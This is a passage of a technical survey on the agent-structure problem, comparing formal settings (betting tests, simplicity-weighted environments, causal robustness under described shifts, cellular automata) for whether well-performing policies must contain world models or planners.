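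The average runs over a stated distribution of histories and tests, and the result depends heavily on that distribution. If only a quarter of the tests have a margin of 0.25 or more, the limit on the fraction of wrong bets among them rises to 0.3. If only a tenth do, the limit is 0.75, which random guessing would satisfy. If every test has a margin of 0.01, guessing randomly on every bet gives an average regret of only 0.02.

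A policy with low average regret can also fail completely on some tests. For example, its average regret could be 0.05 even if its regret were 1 on one test in twenty. For the fully observed case, Nayebi proves an average version of the recovery theorem for transition probabilities, which covers random policies too. Its bound on the average error never falls below the average regret, however many attempts the goals include. The worst-case theorem has no such floor, because it doesn't allow a policy to fail completely on a few transitions.

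Scoring on average makes competence easier to check. In the earlier setting with many goals, a tester had to know how well the best policy would do to confirm that a policy was good enough. Here the best chance of winning is at most 1, so the regret on a bet is at most the chance of losing it. A policy that wins 95 per cent of its bets therefore has an average regret of at most 0.05, and a tester can establish this by counting wins. The method is useful only where events are predictable enough for some policy to win that often.

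### From bets to probabilities

Nayebi's Proposition 1 shows that even perfect betting may reveal only which side of one half a probability lies on, not the probability itself. In the example, an environment starts in one of two hidden states that look identical, and the probability of the first is r, which is more than one half. From the next step on, whatever the policy does, it sees only 0s if the environment started in the first state and only 1s if it started in the second.

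Every test in this environment has a success probability of 0, 1 − r, r or 1. If a run of 0s would satisfy the event, the optimal bet is that it will occur. Otherwise, the optimal bet is that it will not. This rule is the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, so an observer who sees every optimal bet cannot tell the two environments apart, although they give different probabilities to the same events.

The remedy is to have the policy choose, at each of K thresholds λ, between betting on the event and holding a lottery ticket that wins with probability λ. The observer estimates the event's probability as the share of thresholds at which the policy bets on it. Suppose there are ten thresholds, at 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. After an ordinary night, a perfect bettor facing the freezer bets on the ice at the nine lowest thresholds, so the estimate is 0.9. After a power cut, it bets on the ice at only two,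 so the estimate is 0.2. For a randomized policy, the observer averages the probabilities of betting on the event across the thresholds.

Nayebi's Theorem 3 limits the mean squared error of these estimates to

2 × average regret + 1/(4K²).

The square comes from how much regret the policy's mistakes add. For an estimate to be off by e, the policy must choose wrongly at a share e of the thresholds. Wrong choices add the least regret at the thresholds closest to the true probability, where the ticket and the bet are worth almost the same. Mistakes there add about e²/2 in total, so the estimate can be fairly far off even when regret is small.

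| Average regret | Largest typical error, 10 thresholds | Largest typical error, 100 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. With a regret of 0.05, the guarantee is nearly worthless. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, someone who always answers "one half" has a typical error of 0.29. A policy that always bets as if the probability were one half has an average regret of about 0.09 over many evenly spaced thresholds. An uninformed policy can therefore have low regret on threshold bets, so a policy's regret must be very low before its choices reveal much.

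These estimates are separate predictions, and the observer has to query the policy for each one. To recover a compact model that updates itself, Nayebi assumes that the success probabilities of a few core tests are enough to summarise any history, and that a fixed matrix for each action and observation produces the next set of probabilities. The observer must also be able to query the policy after several suitably different histories.

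This theorem requires very low regret. For example, with ten core tests, four actions and five observations, the average regret must be below about 0.00006 for the condition to hold in the simple case where each of ten histories makes one core test certain and the rest impossible. Nayebi expects the assumptions to suit restricted settings that a tester can reset, and prefers the test-by-test method for open-ended settings.

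### Memory

The result about memory is the most useful one for the agent-structure problem, because it concerns something inside the policy. Let M be whatever the policy retains of its history, so that two histories with the same M lead to the same bets. If M is the same after the ordinary night and the power cut, the cook must bet the same way after both. He minimizes his average regret by always betting on solid ice. He then has no regret after an ordinary night, but after a power cut he wins with probability 0.2 when he could have won with probability 0.8, a regret of 0.75. His average regret over the two nights is 0.375.

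Nayebi's Theorem 5 generalises this calculation. Draw a pair of histories that end in the same observation, and draw a test. Let a be the probability that the memory merges the pair and that the test has a success probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. The average regret over such pairs is then at least

a · 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, a is at most 0.15. A perfect bettor can hardly ever merge such histories.

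The theorem sets a lower limit on memory, which can be large. For example, the policy that tracks twenty light switches can be tested with bets on whether each switch is on. Any two arrangements require opposite bets on some test, so perfect betting requires a memory with at least 2^20 values. But the theorem does not require memory to store probabilities. If the ice is solid with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.6 after another, the cook can merge the two histories in memory without betting any worse, because he should bet on the ice in both cases. If he is also offered a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.75, he should bet on the ice after the first history and choose the ticket after the second, so merging them would lead him to make the worse choice after one of them.

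The theorem also doesn't require any particular kind of memory. A policy that keeps a full transcript of its history merges no histories, so it satisfies the theorem automatically. It could also look up each bet in a table indexed by transcripts and tests.

### Modularity and convergence

Two corollaries seem to go further. The first assumes that the tests fall into separate blocks, such as tests about the freezer and tests about the post, and that each block has pairs of histories that require opposite bets on the same test. Low average regret then forces the memory to keep the relevant distinctions in every block, which Nayebi calls informational modularity.

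The guarantee is weaker for rare blocks. With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.01, the probability of a costly merger is at most 0.06 in a block that makes up half of the tests. In a block that makes up 1% of the tests, the formula gives a limit of 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

Even where the guarantee is strong, it does not show that the agent has modules. The cook could remember the freezer and the post as two separate bits, or as a single number from 1 to 4, with the four combinations numbered in any order. Both memories satisfy the corollary. Wentworth's definition of a module requires an interface through which all information passes, and the corollary does not imply one. A related corollary covers hidden regimes that reverse the best bet on the same test, as a power cut does. Nayebi likens the variables that track such regimes to simple emotions,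 but a written note that the power is off could also track the regime.

The other corollary is about two policies with the same tests. It says that their memories are the same up to a relabelling, so that each can be computed from the other. Besides vanishing regret, this needs two assumptions:

- Each memory is minimal, so it merges any two histories that lead to the same confident predictions.
- Whenever two histories lead to different confident predictions, some test has a confidently high success probability after one and a confidently low one after the other.

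The theorem depends on the minimality assumption. Without it, two policies could both bet perfectly while one stored a full transcript and the other a single bit, and nobody could reconstruct the transcript from the bit. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem needed the same kind of assumption. Nayebi's forum post of the same name, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), leaves minimality out of its summary and makes a claim the theorem does not support, that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tasks must have an invertible mapping between them.

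The other assumption excludes some ordinary cases. With γ = 0.25, the cook confidently predicts solid ice after a history that gives it probability 0.9, but makes no confident prediction after a history that gives it probability 0.6. These histories count as different, so the assumption requires a test whose probability is confidently low after one and confidently high after the other. If the only tests are about the ice, there is no such test.

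A relabelling can also be as complicated as a cipher, so it may not preserve any structure that people would recognise. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a stronger result for neural networks. Suppose that, at each of two adjacent layers, a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activity into another's. Then every unit in the earlier layer whose nonlinear response the task uses has a counterpart in the other network that differs at most in scale. For example, if the task requires the nonlinear responses of at least 80 units in a layer of 100, at least 80 of the 100 units match. The paper also proves that, for minimal networks and hard enough tasks, a linear match at the last layer implies linear matches at the earlier layers. These results show that two networks have similar internal structure, which could be true even if neither contains a planner.

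### Tests that a constant bet would pass

If the power never failed and every test checked whether the ice was solid, the cook could always bet on solid ice and have no regret. The good regulator theorem has the same weakness. Nayebi excludes such cases with a non-degeneracy condition. For some margin γ, at least a fraction η of the history-test pairs drawn must have a success probability of at least ½ + γ, and at least a fraction η must have one of at most ½ − γ.

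A constant bet is then wrong on one of these two groups, so its average regret is at least η · 4γ/(1 + 2γ). With η = 0.2 and γ = 0.25, this bound is about 0.13. Any policy with lower average regret must vary its bets.

However, this condition does not guarantee that an optimal policy needs memory. In the reliable freezer example, the ice always has a 0.95 probability of being solid. If half of the tests are for solid ice and the other half are for melted ice, the second half have a success probability of 0.05, so the condition holds with η = 0.5 and γ = 0.45. But a policy that always bets on solid ice is optimal, and it needs only one fact about the freezer and no memory. Because the best bet can vary between tests without depending on history, the memory theorem has to assume separately that different histories reverse the best bet on the same test.

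### Informative or circular

Nayebi acknowledges that much depends on the choice of tests, writing in the forum post *What Capable Agents Must Know* that robust generalisation "selects for the predictive internal structure tested by the evaluation task family". The paper gives an example of structure that goes untested, using two machines that differ only in what would have happened if the policy had acted otherwise. In one machine, a hidden coin toss decides the next state whichever action the policy takes. In the other, the coin decides it if the policy takes action 0, and the reverse of the coin decides it if the policy takes action 1. Each next state has probability one half in both machines under either action, so no bet on the next state can reward a policy for knowing which machine it faces.

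The main results are arguably close to circular, as with Batra's rewards for bets on the next state. A betting goal already requires the policy to predict whether an event will occur, and a threshold bet requires it to estimate how likely the event is. Statisticians use similar bets to get people to state their probabilities. Nayebi's definition of a predictive world model strengthens this objection, since it counts any internal mechanism that is enough to determine the test probabilities.

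The policy also never affects what happens, because the environment carries out the actions. A weather forecaster with no control over the weather could pass every test. The setting therefore lacks the agent-structure problem's starting premise, that the system reliably brings about outcomes, and cannot show that a successful policy plans. It also cannot show that the policy represents values, since each bet comes with its own standard of success. Without a given standard of success, recovery would be harder, because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model with a goal.

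The best defence is that bets are a simplified form of ordinary decisions. Suppose the cook must either start a dish that needs ice or walk to a shop that has ice 70 per cent of the time. His choice is a threshold bet with λ = 0.7, even though nobody has asked him for a probability. Other decisions about the same freezer, with different alternatives, would give him the whole series of thresholds. A policy that handles many such decisions well must act on roughly the right probabilities, even if its designers never thought about prediction.

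The theorems also say things that are not obvious from the definitions. One might have expected perfect answers to every yes-or-no bet to pin down the probabilities, and Proposition 1 shows that they need not. The bounds give a price in regret for each kind of ignorance. When a commenter on the forum post suggested that the results held only in the limit, Nayebi replied that the recovery bounds depend explicitly on the number of goals and the average regret. (The convergence corollary does hold only in the limit.)

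*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to judge between these views, because it replaces bets with actions that have consequences. Its policy acts in one of several environments without knowing which. Suppose that good policies in two of the environments pass through the same state, but the actions worth taking there do not overlap. A policy that does nearly as well as possible in both environments must then reach that state with a different memory in each.

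For example, suppose both routes reach the shared state for certain at step ten, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose also that the right actions are worth at least 1 more than the others, and that the policy's total reward falls at most 0.05 short of the best. The two distributions of memories must then differ by at least 0.71, on a scale where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they never overlap. This argument does not require the policy to predict anything, so the need for memory is not an artefact of betting.

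Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer can approximately decode the environment's dynamics from the agent's memory, but only after adding goals whose values are predictions of the next state. They also assume that the memory contains enough information to estimate those values, rather than deriving this from success at the ordinary goals. The circularity objection therefore applies much more strongly to the claim that a world model can be recovered than to the claim that memory is needed. To answer it, someone would have to show that a natural family of tasks, chosen without prediction in mind, contains enough decisions at enough different stakes.

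## Weighted families of environments

Cross measured robustness by growth rates, and Nayebi averaged regret over tests within one environment. A more familiar approach is to run a policy in a family of environments and either take a weighted average of its scores or require it to do well in all of them. Whether the agent-structure conjecture is true, false or vacuous then depends largely on the weights.

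### One environment, and all of them at once

If the family contains a single environment that the designer knows, the policy doesn't have to work anything out at run time. If the environment is deterministic, a fixed list of actions is enough, such as a list of turns for a known maze. If it is random, the designer can calculate the best response to every history in advance and store the responses in a table. In both cases, the policy can get the best score without a model or a planner, so the conjecture is false.

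Giving every environment equal weight causes the opposite problem. Suppose there are two actions and T steps. At each step, a fair coin toss determines which action earns a point, and the policy then sees the result. Each of the 2^T sequences of tosses is one environment, and all have the same weight. Past tosses carry no information about the next one, so every policy earns a point with probability 1/2 at each step and has an average score of T/2.

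Even the spread of scores is the same for every policy. If we know a deterministic policy and the steps on which it won, we can reconstruct every toss, so each pattern of wins and losses comes from exactly one environment. With T = 20, for example, every deterministic policy gets a perfect score in exactly one of the 1,048,576 environments. No measure based only on the scores can therefore distinguish a planner from a constant policy.

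Whether the conjecture holds here depends on what we compare policies with. If we compare them with the best possible average, T/2, which every policy achieves, then even policies with no agent structure have zero shortfall, and the conjecture is false. If we compare them with the perfect score T, every policy falls short by T/2, so none passes a demanding filter and the conjecture is vacuously true.

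Unequal weights make learning possible. Suppose that one of the two actions, chosen at random at the start, wins 90 per cent of the time. Every sequence of tosses can still occur, but the two sequences in which the same action always wins have a combined probability of about 12 per cent, compared with two in a million under equal weights. A constant policy still averages 10 points out of 20. A policy that uses one bit of memory to repeat whichever action won last averages about 16.

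### Weighting environments by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known unequal weighting. They wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any kind of system, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined it as a policy's average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν.

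V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on some fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

The policy with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI takes the weights as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in, updates them after every observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It has a world model and a planning part by construction. This makes the class look promising for the agent-structure problem, since the best policy is very agent-like.

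However, no program can compute AIXI, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that no computable policy reaches the maximum score. Computable policies can come as close as one likes, because a lookup table can store AIXI's actions for the first k steps. Leike and Hutter's version of the measure discounts later rewards, so when k is large, the remaining steps add little to the score. With a discount factor of 0.9, a table that covers 44 steps is within 0.01 of the best score. With two possible observations at each step, that table has about 17.6 trillion rows.

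Without a cap on program length, then, a near-maximal score implies nothing about structure. Altair's limit statement caps length at n bits but keeps n fixed while the permitted shortfall goes to zero. Only finitely many programs fit in n bits, and each falls short of AIXI's score by some positive amount. Once the permitted shortfall drops below the smallest of these amounts, no program qualifies, so the limit statement is vacuously true. A useful version would have to raise n as the permitted shortfall shrinks, but slowly enough to keep excluding the tables.

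Simple environments also dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on those below 100 bits almost entirely determines the score. The threshold depends on the reference machine, but some threshold exists for any given accuracy because the weights have a finite sum. An infinite class therefore behaves much like a finite one, and a policy can score well by memorising what to do in the heaviest environments.

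### How the reference machine changes the ranking

For some purposes, the choice of reference machine hardly matters. Changing it alters every K by at most a constant, because a program for one machine can run on another through a fixed-length translator. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when a predictor based on these weights faces a deterministic computable sequence, changing the machine therefore changes the number of errors only by a constant.

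An agent that acts has no such protection, because a single action can permanently cut it off from the evidence that would have corrected its beliefs. Leike and Hutter's simplest example starts from AIXI's first action, a. They define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever to any policy that begins with a, and 1 forever to every other policy. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program and a weight of, say, 0.999. Under the new machine's weights, AIXI, which still uses the old ones, scores at most 0.001, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

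A second construction can favor any computable policy. It uses an environment that behaves like the ordinary weighted mixture as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Following the policy produces no evidence against this environment, since the observations are the same as in the ordinary mixture. An agent with these weights will therefore keep to the policy unless it expects the policy to earn almost nothing. As a result, the policy "do nothing" has a nearly maximal score for some reference machines.

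For agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that makes all policies equally good. It reads a string of random bits before each program and uses them to decide, at each step, whether to swap the agent's two actions. All strings have the same weight, so whatever the agent does has the same effect on average. This reproduces the coin-toss family inside a weighting that is supposed to favour simplicity.

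These results show that no conjecture of the form "policies with high Legg–Hutter scores are agents" can hold for every reference machine. On some machines a policy that does nothing has a nearly perfect score, and on others AIXI, which models its environment and plans, has a nearly minimal one. The conjecture has to specify a machine or a restricted set of machines, and its truth may depend on that choice.

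Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in these examples are contrived and think their results could guide the search for a natural machine, but nobody has found one. Requiring short translators to and from some standard machine does not help much, because the translators are short in both directions for a simple policy such as "do nothing". A guaranteed error of 0.001 requires about ten bits in one of them. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

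Dropping the weights does not avoid the problem. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and Leike and Hutter prove that no policy in this class is dominated. If one policy outperforms another in some environment, there is a first history at which the two act differently. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then always rewards the outperformed policy and never rewards the other. Coherence theorems rely on selection to remove dominated strategies, so they would not rule out any policy in this class.

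Apart from the random swapping of actions, these constructions all use irreversible punishments or rewards. Leike and Hutter mention an exception to their results about bad weights. The effect of the initial weights wears off in Markov decision processes where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, provided that it cares about an ever more distant future. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also assumes that mistakes are reversible.

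### Adapting to described shifts

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines robustness without weights, over a family of altered versions of one environment. The agent must do well in all of them, but it is told what has been altered.

The environment is a causal Bayesian network. It has a finite set of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its direct causes. Adding a decision D and a utility U turns the network into a causal influence diagram. The agent may observe some of the variables before it decides. Richens and Everitt make two assumptions:

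- The decision has no effect on the variables that determine the utility, apart from the utility itself. A weather forecast meets this condition, but steering a car does not.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the variables. Otherwise a constant policy might be enough.

A local intervention changes the value of a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. It might set the variable to 0, add 3 to it, or swap true and false. Richens and Everitt use only local interventions because one can describe them without knowing which way the arrows in the causal graph point. They also allow mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with a stated probability. The agent receives a description σ of the intervention and must choose a policy whose expected utility is within δ of the best for the altered environment. The shortfall from the best, called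 regret, is measured as an absolute amount, not a fraction.

Their first theorem concerns an agent with δ = 0. For almost all diagrams that meet the assumptions, the agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine every arrow and probability in the network of direct and indirect causes of the utility, including those for variables the agent never observes. To recover this network from the policies, an observer has to know the utility function and which variables there are.

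Suppose a driver must choose between the main road and a back road. The back road saves 30 minutes if the main road is jammed and loses 10 minutes if it isn't, so it is worth taking when the chance of a jam is above one quarter. Roadworks make jams more likely, but the driver can see neither the roadworks nor the jam. An observer announces that with probability q the council will do something about the roadworks, and that otherwise the police will clear the main road. If the chance of a jam after the council's action is p, the overall chance is qp. A perfect driver switches to the back road when qp reaches one quarter, so the observer can calculate p as 1/(4q), using the value of q at which the driver switches.

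| Council's action | Chance of a jam, p | Driver switches at q |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the roadworks | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Make sure the roadworks go ahead | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Leave them alone | 0.62 | 0.40 |

The first two rows differ, so roadworks affect jams. The third row then gives the chance of roadworks on an ordinary day, since 0.62 = 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.40. The observer has recovered the whole network from one driver's choice of road.

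A driver who knew only the correlation would fail these tests if δ is small enough. Suppose he knows how often roadworks and jams occur together but thinks jams cause roadworks. He would expect the chance of a jam to stay at 0.62 when the roadworks are suspended, and would switch at 0.40 in all three cases. His mistakes would cost him at most about 2.9 minutes, so the tests cannot rule him out if δ is three minutes.

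Richens and Everitt's second theorem covers this kind of imperfection. The error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the observer may miss arrows with weak effects but won't add false ones. Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 random networks of two hidden variables, and recovered the right arrow about 90 per cent of the time even when the permitted regret was 30 per cent of the difference in utility between the two decisions. The simulated agents calculated the best decision from the true network and then sometimes deviated from it, so the simulation tests the recovery method but gives no evidence about what trained systems learn.

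### Whether the premise presupposes causal knowledge

An obvious objection is that the theorem assumes its conclusion. An agent that responds correctly to "the council has suspended the roadworks" must already know what roadworks do, so finding causal knowledge in its policy is no surprise.

Richens and Everitt are aware of this kind of circularity. They criticise attempts to draw the same conclusion from earlier work on causal inference, because that work assumes that agents reason from causal assumptions. Deep learning systems exploit many other regularities, which might have been enough for good performance. Their own theorem assumes that the agent makes good decisions, but nothing about how it makes them. They also argue that describing the shift to the agent makes its task easier. An agent that performs well without the description could perform equally well with it by ignoring it, so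 the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does.

The reply succeeds against the charge of strict circularity. It is also not obvious that choices about a single utility would reveal the relations between hidden variables several steps upstream. But the premise is very demanding, and the result depends heavily on the mixtures. Announcing a probability q that the police will not clear the road has the same effect as offering the driver a series of bets at different odds. Like Nayebi's threshold bets, the tests elicit each probability to any desired accuracy. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would reveal only part of the network.

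The reply also depends on the agent adapting without further practice. A driver who knows nothing about roadworks could try both roads for a few weeks after every change and keep to the faster one. His final choices would be nearly perfect in every altered environment, and an observer who collected them could reconstruct the network, even though the driver never knew it. The information would have come from the altered environments, one at a time. Richens and Everitt therefore restrict their conclusion about agents to those that use only prior knowledge and the description of the shift.

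For agents that do retrain, the theorem implies that a training method can guarantee good policies after every shift only if its training data are enough to identify the causal network. Without further assumptions, records of how often roadworks and jams coincide are not enough to determine which causes the other. So no method that learns from those records alone can guarantee good decisions after the council intervenes.

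The theorem establishes little about structure. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that one could answer the same questions from either. But the driver could use a card instead of a causal model. A true-or-false variable has four local interventions (leave it, make it true, make it false, swap it), so roadworks and jams together have sixteen combinations. The card needs to list only the chance of a jam under each combination, with no causal arrows. For any mixture of them, the driver can take the weighted average and compare it with one quarter, without any search.

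A limit on description length would disfavor the card as the number of variables grew. With twenty true-or-false variables, the card would need 4^20 entries, about 1.1 trillion. If no variable has more than three direct causes, the network needs at most 160 probabilities and a list of arrows. Short policies that adapt to every shift might therefore have to store something like the network, but Richens and Everitt do not limit description length or prove this.

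The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment is awkward for the agent-structure problem, which starts from systems that steer their surroundings. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this assumption. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version of their result for agents whose actions affect the environment, such as an industrial robot that moves and transforms products. They also give an algorithm that extracts the causal knowledge from optimal policies.

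The later theorem on goals instead keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Richens and colleagues suggest that the two results belong to a hierarchy of abilities, such as coping with new environments or new tasks, that require different amounts of causal knowledge. In the 2024 setting, coping with new environments is the more demanding ability. An agent that handles every shift for one utility function has enough information to make optimal decisions for any other utility function on the same variables.

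### Policies in elementary cellular automata

None of these theorems describes how scores are distributed among ordinary policies. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, measured this distribution in elementary cellular automata, which are simple enough to run thousands of policies. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Hernández-Orallo placed an agent on one cell of a 21-cell ring.

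At each step the agent reads three bits from its surroundings. It then stays or moves one cell, and keeps, flips or sets the content of its cell. Its reward, scaled between 0 and 1, is the number of 1s around it, with nearer cells counting for more. The policies are programs of up to twenty instructions in a language with six distinct instructions. Hernández-Orallo generated 1,900 programs at random, added 100 agents that acted at random, and ran each for 300 steps from the same starting row.

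| Rule | Lowest score | Average | Highest | Average for random actions | Complexity of simplest best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 6 |
| 110 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 3 |
| 122 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 6 |
| 164 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 11 |

The random agents' scores were close together, while the programs' scores were widely spread. Under rule 184, the programs' scores formed clusters, with many near 0.95 and almost none between 0.8 and 0.9. Longer programs scored hardly any higher on average. The correlation between a program's score and its complexity was between 0.03 and 0.17. Hernández-Orallo estimated complexity, on a scale from 0 to 20, by compressing each program.

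The complexity of the simplest best program is an unreliable measure of difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo ran the policies one after another without resetting the row, and increased the sample from 1,900 programs to 9,500, this complexity rose from 7 to 15 for rule 110. He prefers to measure difficulty by how many programs one would have to sample to get close to the best score.

For the agent-structure problem, the study is most useful as a baseline. The language has no loops, and its programs choose a move only by adding constants and stored bits. A program of twenty instructions can reach back about twenty bits, or seven observations. None of these programs can simulate the automaton or compare plans, yet one scored 0.99 under rule 184. A high score in this setting is therefore not evidence of planning, and testing whether planners do better would require a richer policy language.

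Hernández-Orallo also proves that the simplest optimal policy for an environment is at most slightly more complex than the environment itself, apart from a term for the length of the run. The proof builds such a policy from a program for the environment and an instruction to try every policy on it and pick the best. This policy combines a world model with a brute-force search. The result bears on simplicity weighting because it means that any simple environment has a short optimal policy that is recognisably agent-like. But the environment may have other short optimal policies too, and the proof doesn't account for how long the search would take.

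A complex environment can have a simple best policy. For example, an environment may produce an incompressible stream of observations and reward the agent for repeating each one. The best policy then just copies its input, like the copying policy in Cross's setting. Among the four automata, the complexity of a rule's patterns did not match how hard it was to score well. Weighting environments by their simplicity therefore does not weight them by how little agency they require.

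### Control in Conway's Game of Life

The settings so far keep the policy separate from its environment. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) proposed a setting in which the policy is a pattern in the same grid as everything else. The Game of Life is a two-dimensional cellular automaton. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are.

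Flint asks whether someone who can arrange only a small region of the starting grid can make a chosen pattern, such as a huge smiley face, appear across a much larger region after some number of steps. The other cells start at random. He hypothesizes that any small pattern that can do this amounts to an AI. The task resembles Wentworth's premise because success means steering distant parts of the world. Influence also travels through the grid at a limited speed, as in physics.

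No pattern can succeed in every environment. One commenter pointed out that another part of the grid might contain the same machine, set to draw a frown instead. Flint suggested that a pattern should count as successful if it succeeds in at least 1 per cent of randomly chosen environments.

Random surroundings contain few such rivals. Any particular pattern of n cells appears at a given place with probability 2^(−n), so a random region of 10^120 cells should contain most patterns of up to about 398 cells, roughly a 20 by 20 square. A commenter, Oscar Cunningham, thought this was almost certainly too small for anything clever. The region settles into small stable or repeating patterns, which hobbyists call ash.

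This weighting is uniform, as in the coin-toss family, but it applies to starting states and leaves the laws of the environment fixed. The laws turn nearly all starting states into the same kind of debris, called ash, so a policy can exploit that similarity. The practical difficulty is clearing the ash. Cunningham fired gliders (small moving patterns) at it along twenty adjacent lanes to try to carve a path. Another commenter, who had tried a similar experiment, described the result as a "stalagmite of ash". Dave Greene later reported that hobbyists had made a lot of progress during 2021, and he thought a reliable clearing mechanism was much more likely than before.

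If such a mechanism exists, it may count against Flint's hypothesis. The commenter itaibn0 argued that random ash is statistically the same everywhere, so a single strategy for clearing it should work across the whole grid. The designer might need great intelligence to find that strategy, but could then build it into the starting pattern. The intelligence would belong to the designer, as Block said of his conversation machine, and the pattern would only repeat a routine.

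Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly on the largest scale, yet rearranging it seems to require something like an AI. If unintelligent machines could do it, he would rather study those machines. The commenter answered that our universe is uniform only at that scale. At smaller scales it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is valuable because it can deal with such variety, which random ash lacks. Wentworth's argument for run-time search makes the same point, that a single routine is enough where the surroundings always call for the same actions.

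Paul Christiano raised a different problem, which is that the Game of Life is not reversible. Many different grids can lead to the same next grid, so disorder can disappear. The known laws of physics don't allow this, and he noted that under reversible laws such a task must be impossible on average.

A counting argument shows how severe the restriction is. Suppose an automaton is reversible, the designer sets k cells of a finite grid, and the target fixes the values of m cells. Different starting grids must end as different grids, so the target appears in at most a fraction 2^(k − m) of surroundings. If the target fixes seven more cells than the designer sets, this bound is 1/128, which is below Flint's 1 per cent. No pattern, however intelligent, could draw a large picture from a small region, so the hypothesis would be vacuously true.

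Cunningham suggested an automaton called Critters, which is reversible and can still support universal computers. For Flint's question to be worth asking there, orderly surroundings, such as mostly empty space, would need more weight. Another commenter compared this order to fuel, because a machine under reversible laws can make one region more orderly only by making another less orderly.

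## Why no setting has become standard

Four simple policies make the settings easier to compare. One always takes the same action. Another is a lookup table with finitely many rows and one fixed action for every other input. A third copies a signal, taking whichever action the current observation shows. The fourth is a planner, which uses an explicit model of its environment to compare courses of action before it acts. Only the planner is an agent in the sense of the working hypothesis, so a good setting would let it pass and distinguish it from any others that pass.

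### Four policies in every setting

Each cell in the middle columns shows whether some policy of that kind can pass the setting's performance test. The last column shows whether the setting's definition of structure distinguishes between the policies that pass.

| Setting and test | Constant | Table | Copier | Planner | Does the definition of structure separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good regulator: most predictable outcome | If one action suits every state | Yes | If the state shows the right action | Yes | No, all four count as models |
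| Linear regulator: zero error despite small changes to the plant | No | Not in the class | No | Not in the class | It picks out the integrator, which is none of the four |
| Short programs: right on every tested input | If one action is always right | If its rows fit | If the signal is always right | If it fits | Only the table from the rest |
| Finite automata: faster growth than any constant policy | No | No | Yes, in the corridors | If fixed memory is enough | No, both have loops |
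| Many goals up to a fixed depth | No | Yes | No | Yes | No, the probabilities are recoverable from both |
| Optimal for one reward | In some environments | Yes | In some environments | Yes | No, all carry the same number of bits |
| Optimal for every state-action reward | No | No | No | Yes | No, a list of inequalities also passes |
| Bets that depend on the past | No | Yes | No | Yes | No, both keep the needed distinctions |
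| Simplicity-weighted environments | On some reference machines | Yes | On some reference machines | If its beliefs suit the machine | The setting has no definition |
| Optimal after every described shift | No | No | No | Yes | No, the driver's card also passes |

A linear copier fails whether it takes its signal from the disturbance or from the error. The rule u = −d, which uses the disturbance, leaves an error once the equipment changes, and proportional control, which uses the error, always leaves one.

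A table passes the test with many goals as long as its rows can refer to the progress made so far. The copier fails that test because it ignores the goal. It also fails the bets, because the closed freezer door looks the same after a power cut as after an ordinary night. A table can pass the bets even if there are infinitely many possible histories, because scoring on average lets it leave out the improbable ones.

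When a policy must be optimal for every state-action reward, the table fails because there are infinitely many rewards and it has only one default action for all those it doesn't list. The planner is then the only one of the four to pass, so Batra's setting seems the best of the ten, but a slightly cleverer list also passes. A policy is optimal for a reward exactly when a finite set of linear inequalities holds, one for each state and alternative action. The factory machine has four deterministic policies with two inequalities each, so a program can store all eight, check which pair holds, and always choose optimally without ever predicting what the machine will do. With 20 states and 5 actions, the list would have to cover about 95 trillion policies. A limit on length would exclude it, but Batra's theorems have none.

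The driver's card does the same for described shifts. A plain table fails because the announced probability can take infinitely many values, but storing sixteen chances and taking a weighted average is enough.

### How a setting can decide the answer in advance

The four policies also help show when the choice of setting already decides whether the conjecture is true. Suppose the conjecture is that every policy that passes has agent-like structure.

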